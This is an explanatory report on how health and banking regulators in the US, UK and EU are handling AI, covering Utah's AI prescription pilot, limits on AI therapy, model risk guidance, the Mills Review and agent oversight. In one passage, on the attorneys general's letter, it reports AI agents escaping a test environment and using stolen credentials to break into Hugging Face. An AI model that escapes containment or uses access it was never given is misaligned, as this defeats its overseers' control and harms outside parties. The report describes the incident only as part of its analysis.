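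Utah has meanwhile expanded its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October it included pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Yesil reports that the new pilots extend to first prescriptions for acne. This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already decided that the drug suits the patient. In *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), Hooper Lundy & Bookman expects similar disputes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have the same type of programme.

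### States that restrict AI therapy

Some states have instead restricted the use of AI in mental health care. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions by itself. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law earlier that year, which also bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

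Utah chose a lighter rule for mental health chatbots too. Since May 2025 it has allowed them, but they must tell users that they are not human. The state also limits advertising through the chatbots and the sale of what users tell them.

The Illinois ban protects people from products presented as therapists, but it probably does little for someone who confides in a general chatbot not marketed as therapy. It may also keep out products that help. In a randomised trial published in 2025, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot would be safe without supervision. A state could allow such a product under supervision and require similar evidence before letting it operate unsupervised.

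### Britain's experiments

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has tried to learn from individual products before rewriting its rules. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies and the health service on problems that existing rules handle badly, such as false statements by LLMs and how to monitor AI after it is sold. Joining the Airlock doesn't authorise a company to sell its product, whereas Utah's programme lets a company do something that the law would otherwise forbid.

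In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. One problem is that much medical software has been in the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. In 2024 the MHRA said it planned to move many AI products into higher classes, which require an outside assessment.

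In June 2025, Great Britain tightened its rules on monitoring medical devices after sale. Manufacturers must now collect data on how their devices perform in use and report serious incidents within 15 days. This should help more with faults that somebody notices than with missed diagnoses, which are harder to notice.

### The case for looser rules, and against

Supporters of looser rules argue that a lack of care already harms patients. In its application, Doctronic cited a report that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Some counties have no provider. The company charges $4 for a renewal, according to Techdatorom, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians.

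Doctronic also cites estimates that missed medication costs the United States between $100 billion and $300 billion a year, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it causes 125,000 preventable deaths. The pilot could prevent at most part of this harm, because people also miss doses when they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug, and easier renewals won't solve those problems.

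The company's best argument is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines might be more careful than the practice it replaces, even if it falls short of the reassessment the licensing board describes. The state has heard anecdotes that the AI takes a fuller medical history, but says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

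A physician who renews a prescription may, however, have the patient's records. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require Doctronic to have them too, and compared the advantages with the information that clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. An AI without the records depends on what the patient remembers to mention, and she may not know that her last blood test showed a problem.

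Easier renewals could also lead patients to miss some care. Physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to see a patient and check for other problems, as the *JAMA Health Forum* article points out. Utah's requirement for regular visits should reduce this risk if Doctronic enforces it. The article also criticizes the lack of a plan for independent evaluation and Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaim liability for the AI's errors. Doctronic's agreement with the state preserves patients' right to sue, but accepting the terms of service might make their case harder to win.

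Utah could test both sides' claims about patients' health by randomly assigning willing patients to renew through the AI or in the usual way, then comparing how often they run out of medicine, suffer side effects or go to hospital. Instead, the state has scheduled most of its measures of benefit for the later phases, when physicians will no longer approve each renewal in advance.

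## How have financial regulators responded?

Financial regulators supervise the banks and insurers that use AI, so their rules mostly concern how a firm chooses, tests and controls its systems. They seldom approve the software itself, whereas the FDA can keep a medical device off the market until its maker produces evidence. In the United States, the main text was guidance on models from 2011, which predated LLMs. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with a version that is less demanding of banks and does not cover LLMs or AI agents.

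### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Model risk management means a bank's procedures for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. The guidance warned that a model with errors can do harm, and so can a sound model used for the wrong purpose. A score that ranks credit card customers well may misjudge small businesses.

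Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with a reason to look for a model's faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to make the bank fix them. The guidance also noted that staff who use a model are less likely to question results that favour them.

For a new loan model, the main steps were roughly these:

1. Before launch, people who didn't build the model and have no stake in it check its design, data and assumptions. If they find serious flaws, the bank doesn't use it, or uses it only under very tight limits.
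2. After launch, the bank watches for changes in its customers, products or markets that could make the model less accurate.
3. The bank compares the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did.
4. It records when staff override the model, and whether they were right.
5. It reviews the model at least once a year.

The same steps applied to models that a bank bought from a supplier.

The record of overrides is especially useful for judging human review. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants and underwriters approve 100 of them anyway. If 98 of the 100 repay, the underwriters are probably using relevant information that the model lacks, and the bank should revise the model. If 30 default, the bank should examine the underwriters' decisions instead. Earnest, the student lender, allegedly kept no record of overrides.

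### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the two texts in detail, and most of the table below follows it.

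| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only a complex one, which excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules |
| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Out of scope |
| Which banks | All, with less expected of those that use models little | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
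| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Staff overrides | Record and analyse them | No mention in the section on monitoring |
| The board | Approves the bank's policy and reviews it every year, or delegates this | No specific duties |
| Models from suppliers | Validate them and plan for the supplier's failure | Validate them, with no explicit call for a contingency plan |
| If a bank departs from the guidance | Unclear, because the text wasn't binding but spoke of "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

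Some of this is sensible. A small bank with one simple credit score doesn't need the procedures of a Wall Street firm, and reviewing every minor model each year can take time that staff should spend on the important ones. Regulators also kept the core of the old text, including effective challenge and the comparison of predictions with outcomes.

However, the narrower definition leaves out some software that has caused trouble. Bank of America's fraud filter, which froze the accounts of people on unemployment benefits, used a simple set of flags, so it probably wouldn't count as a model, and neither would a knockout rule like Earnest's. They may not have counted in 2011 either, since a flag isn't an estimate. The 2026 text leaves the controls for tools it doesn't cover to each bank's own governance, without specifying what those controls should be.

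The new guidance also says that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The old guidance also allowed early use, but its main example was a lack of data. A bank that fears losing customers to a faster rival could easily call its need urgent, so banks might use the exception to deploy many models hastily.

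### Why leave out the newest AI?

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason has some merit. A supplier can change an LLM at any time, and the LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so a validation report could be out of date within weeks. Detailed rules might also require banks to run tests that soon stop being useful.

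But the basic steps of the 2011 guidance would work for an LLM. Whoever built the model, independent staff can test it on past loan files with known outcomes and repeat the test after each update. The regulators could have applied these steps to LLMs and left the technical details for later. Instead, the guidance covers conventional credit scores that banks have used for years but not newly installed LLMs.

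An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about agents themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The request would only collect evidence and opinions, and any new guidance would come later.

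### The duties that still apply

Banks still face limits on how they use LLMs, although the guidance excludes these models. A footnote says that regulators can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell likewise says that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general expectations for risk management at banks. Regulators fined Bank of America over its fraud filter, which shows that they can punish a bad system without any guidance on models.

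The 2026 guidance's promise of no criticism matters because criticism is the mildest action an examiner can take, and often the first. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has never tested its loan model on its own customers. She can't criticize the bank merely for ignoring the guidance. She has to show that the omission broke a law or was unsafe, which is much easier after the model has lost money or harmed somebody.

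"Unsafe or unsound" is also mainly a test of danger to the bank. A model that approves too many bad loans could clearly meet that test. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of applicants does them real harm, but it costs the bank little profit and may never threaten its finances, so the applicants' protection has to come from lending law.

### Reasons for refusal and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant the right to the specific reasons for the refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender can't withhold those reasons on the grounds that its algorithm is too complex to explain. A year later it added that a lender can't pick the closest item on a sample form if that item isn't the true reason. Because the right comes from the Act, a lender that uses an LLM has to respect it regardless of what the guidance on models covers.

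A lender that uses an LLM may find it hard to explain a refusal accurately, because the model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. In the neighbourhood experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral often gave "Other" as the reason when it refused applications from Hispanic areas. A real lender that gave an applicant that reason would be breaking the law, but to challenge it, the applicant would have to realise that she was entitled to a more specific one.

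Federal policy against disparate impact has become much weaker. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against it. In July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. When the OCC changed its guidance on models in April 2026, it also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scores, including an appendix on compliance.

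Supporters of this policy argue that the Act bans discrimination, not unequal results, and that the threat of lawsuits pushes lenders to balance their approvals by race. The first point is a serious legal argument, but the policy removes claims based on unequal results, which are the claims best suited to AI. A model that never receives an applicant's race can produce unequal results without anyone intending to discriminate, so a regulator who may look only for intentional discrimination will usually find nothing.

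States enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, so lenders can't safely ignore the issue. Borrowers' protection therefore depends more than before on which state they live in.

### The states ask for more

In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what they want in any federal law:

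- safety tests and standards under federal oversight, led by experts;
- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings;
- experienced people who can make safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to control the pace of development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no override of state laws, and authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

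The letter is mainly about AI developers. Its chief example is an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attorneys general named the financial system among several things that unchecked AI could endanger, but the incident didn't involve a bank's loan or trading decisions. The last demand matters most for borrowers because it would protect cases like the one against Earnest.

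Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the attorneys general's appeal with the approach of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. State banking regulators have taken a more practical step. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far smaller than the $30 billion threshold at which the federal guidance is meant to apply. The playbook is optional, so its effect will depend on how many states adopt it and whether their examiners have the skill to judge banks' answers.

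### Britain's "wait and see" dispute

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, accused the FCA and the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal, the committee worried about opaque credit decisions, unregulated advice from chatbots, fraud, the exclusion of vulnerable customers, and financial firms' dependence on a few American technology companies. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident.

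The committee had two main requests. It asked both regulators to run stress tests on AI. These could cover, for example, how banks would cope if a shared AI supplier failed for three days or if automated traders all sold at once. It also asked the FCA to explain, before the end of 2026, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand their firms' systems.

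The regulators committed to little in their first replies. The FCA said it would review the report. It had opposed rules specific to AI, arguing that the technology changes too quickly. The Bank of England said it had already taken steps to assess the risks and would respond in due course.

The FCA's objection is fair when applied to detailed technical rules, which the committee hadn't asked for. A stress test can simulate a supplier's failure without specifying which model the supplier sells. Guidance on what a manager must understand would also remain useful when the model changes.

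### What the Mills Review recommended

Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA, published in July, kept the two main sets of duties on firms. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm makes named people responsible for its main activities. If the firm breaks the rules, the regulator can fine or ban the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

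The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* sets out seven recommendations. In short, the FCA should:

1. review within three to six months which AI services it ought to regulate, and consider asking for stronger powers over critical suppliers;
2. coordinate with other regulators on risks that affect many firms;
3. monitor the move towards autonomous AI, explain how existing duties apply to it and support better model risk management;
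4. expand its AI Lab so that it can test models itself;
5. develop a framework for agents that act for customers;
6. use AI agents in its own supervision;
7. develop a free public service that uses AI to give financial information and guidance.

The first recommendation addresses an existing gap in regulation. Someone who asks a general chatbot which debt to pay first may get something very like financial advice from a company that the FCA doesn't regulate. In a survey for the FCA, 16% of consumers said they used AI to help with their finances, while the review says only 9% use traditional financial advice. Banning such answers would protect some people from bad advice but leave others with none, so the FCA has to compare using a chatbot with what people would otherwise do.

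The AI Lab could do most to prevent harm. At present, regulators mostly see the tests that firms or their suppliers chose to run. If the FCA could test a widely used lending model itself, it might find a flaw before dozens of lenders adopted the model. The FCA should be more careful about using agents in its own supervision. An official who relies on an agent to identify risky firms may miss the ones it doesn't flag, for the same reasons that clinicians miss patients when an alert doesn't go off.

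The review proposes that customers give their own AI agents a limited mandate that they can withdraw. A customer might let an agent move up to £500 a month between her savings accounts, but not pay anyone else. Her bank would check the mandate each time the agent acted, without asking her again. Payment rules currently assume that a person approves each transaction. A mandate would make sense for small transfers that are easy to reverse. If the bank itself enforced the limit, the agent couldn't exceed it.

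A&O Shearman note that none of the firms consulted for the review wanted to change senior managers' accountability, though many wanted clearer guidance on it. This might mean that the regime works well, or that firms don't yet find it very demanding on AI.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October, before the committee's deadline, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from its supervision, its talks with firms and the work of its AI Lab (the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, so they don't add new ones.

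The FCA urged firms to focus on outcomes for consumers and on resilience, the ability to keep working when something fails (Prickett, 2026, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*). It also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Depending too much on a provider is a different problem from a doctor trusting a diagnosis too much, but each can make the other worse. A bank that has dismissed its own modellers may be unable to replace its supplier or to tell when the supplier's model has gone wrong.

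Published examples are easier for a firm to use than a general duty to deliver good outcomes. The FCA can also cite them later, because a manager who ignored a published example of poor practice will find it harder to argue that she took reasonable steps. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement over failings it detected at more than 200 firms. These lawyers sell compliance advice, and their forecast does not show that the FCA has penalised any firm.

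In November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wider audience is sensible because a customer's agent may well come from a technology company. But the FCA has much less power over companies it doesn't regulate, which makes the review of its remit more urgent.

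### Europe worries about who will do the checking

Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for banks in the EU, were concerned that banks might not keep enough people to oversee their AI. National supervisors and the European Central Bank apply the EBA's rules. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* reports that the EBA has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI.

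HSBC is considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, assuming AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and Nordea plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs. The affected departments check customers' identities, process loans and investigate fraud, so they employ many of the people who would notice a faulty AI output.

Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said people should check AI's results in credit assessments, and should do so at many points in a long process instead of only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted that banks can automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree, but wanted them to keep "some minimum level of human on the loop".

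A simple calculation shows why the EBA wants checks along the way. Suppose a loan application passes through five AI steps, each of which is right 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%,

so about 49 in every 1,000 applications contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may have no way to tell that the first step misread a payslip.

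Checking every step is expensive. If a bank handles 10,000 applications a day and each check takes one minute, checking each application once at the end takes about 21 people working eight hours without a break. Checking all five steps takes about 104. A bank that has cut its staff to save money is unlikely to hire them back as reviewers. It could instead have people check a random sample at each step, plus the cases where the AI is unsure. This would cost much less and show how often each step fails, but it would leave most individual mistakes uncorrected.

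The job cuts may be smaller than announced. The European Banking Federation, which represents the banks, said that labour shortages and strong unions would lead many banks to retrain staff, and that predictions that half the workforce would disappear weren't coming true. An analyst at Forrester Research said that productivity figures don't yet show the gains that would justify replacing people on a large scale. The concern that cuts weaken oversight is also unconfirmed, as nobody in the report pointed to a bank that missed errors because it had dismissed the people who would have caught them.

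### Does accountability matter more than a human in the loop?

Some officials doubt that a human in the loop is the right goal. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important.

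A good deal of evidence supports making managers responsible for results rather than requiring a person to approve each decision. Nobody could have approved Knight Capital's 4 million trades one by one, and doctors with training and reference books still accepted wrong advice. Requiring a signature can therefore add little real oversight. A manager who is responsible for the results can choose whichever controls are effective, such as automatic limits for trading and careful human review for unusual loans.

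Accountability gives the manager a motive to choose well, but the strength of that motive depends on how likely a failure is to be discovered. Suppose that testing a loan model properly costs £1 million, and the penalty for skipping the test is £5 million. If the regulator catches one in ten firms that skip it, the expected penalty is £500,000, so skipping the test looks cheaper. Mills argues that personal accountability helps because it discourages firms from treating sanctions as "a priced risk". A manager who could lose her career can't pass that loss on to shareholders. But even the threat of a ban won't deter her much if she thinks nobody will find the problem.

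A financial motive isn't enough by itself, either. Knight's loss was about 38 times its fine, so it already had a strong financial reason to control its software, and it still failed to do so. The threat of a larger fine would have made little difference. An explicit requirement for automatic blocks was more useful because it specified what firms had to build.

Accountability could help most where other people bear the losses, as when a lender wrongly refuses good applicants. A regulator is also least likely to notice these failures, because neither the applicants nor the lender can easily see them. For accountability to work in lending, the regulator has to collect evidence on refusals instead of waiting for complaints.

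If the accountable manager has to prove that she took reasonable steps, she might also put a human in the loop just to have evidence, because a reviewer's name on every decision is easy to add and looks like good evidence. The regulator can prevent this by asking what errors the reviewers caught.

Firms may also try to shift responsibility to someone else. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since 24 November, make customers responsible for what their own AI agents do in their accounts, even when the agent makes a mistake. Several of the largest US banks have similarly tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. The banks have some justification, since they can't test or control an agent that a customer chose, but the customer is even less able to test it. US law limits a customer's liability for payments she didn't authorise,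 and a bank can't remove that protection by contract, but a payment made by an agent she let into her account may well count as authorised.

The Mills Review expects that a firm will ask the customer to confirm every step if it can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake. Customers would then approve a long series of payments that they barely read. So the officials are right that accountability comes first, in the sense that someone has to decide which checks are worth having. But accountability doesn't replace those checks, and in lending it will achieve little unless the regulator looks for unreported harm.

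### Closer questions about agents

US regulators are now asking banks about the technology that their guidance doesn't cover. By June, they had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, and whether they used agents in cyber defence or Chinese technology. The report relies on six unnamed sources.

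According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, regulators want to know whether a bank sets clear limits on what an agent may do, how it monitors and approves the agent's actions, whether it can reconstruct a decision afterwards, and how fast it can shut the agent down. These are good questions, and Knight would have had poor answers to most of them. But the regulators were still mainly gathering information and hadn't issued binding rules. If a bank said it needed an hour to stop an agent, an examiner would have no published standard for judging whether that was too long.

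The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious failure. CFi.CN reports that regulators want backups that are completely separate from a bank's main systems. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. Much of the concern is about attackers who use AI, and it stems partly from a hack of South Korean banks in which the attacker probably used AI agents, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Good backups would help a bank recover from an attack or a supplier's failure, but they wouldn't help a customer who was wrongly refused a loan.

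### How the approaches differ

The table compares the main approaches by who has to act, when a regulator can step in, and what it can do to those who don't comply.

| Approach | Who must act | When the regulator can step in | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on models | The bank | Before or after harm, but only with questions and advice | None for departing from it |
| US banking law | The bank | Before or after harm, if it finds a violation or an unsafe practice | Orders and fines |
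| US lending law | The lender | Mostly after a refusal | Fines, settlements and lawsuits |
| UK Consumer Duty | The firm | Before or after harm | Fines and compensation |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A named manager | Mostly after the firm breaks a rule | A personal fine or ban |
| EBA's position on oversight | The bank | Before harm, through national supervisors | Depends on supervisors' existing powers |
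| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The model's provider and the lender | Before or after harm | Fines |

Suppose a US bank starts screening loan applications with an LLM in January 2028, without testing it on the bank's own customers, and the rules are the same as today's. The US guidance on models wouldn't cover the LLM. An examiner could object if bad loans threatened the bank, but applicants who were wrongly refused would have to rely on their right to an explanation, discrimination law and any protection their state offers.

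In Britain, the FCA could ask how the bank knew that the system gave customers good outcomes, and which manager had approved it. The FCA wouldn't need to prove that the system discriminated or endangered the bank. But it would have to learn about the system first, and it supervises too many firms to inspect every model.

In the EU, the provider would have to test the LLM for accuracy and design it for human oversight before selling it as a credit-scoring system. Before using it, the bank would have to assign trained people to oversee it and assess its effects on applicants' rights. These duties are the most demanding of the three on paper because they apply before anyone has been refused credit. If the bank had started using the system in November 2027 instead, the exemption for systems already in use would have covered it until it was significantly redesigned.
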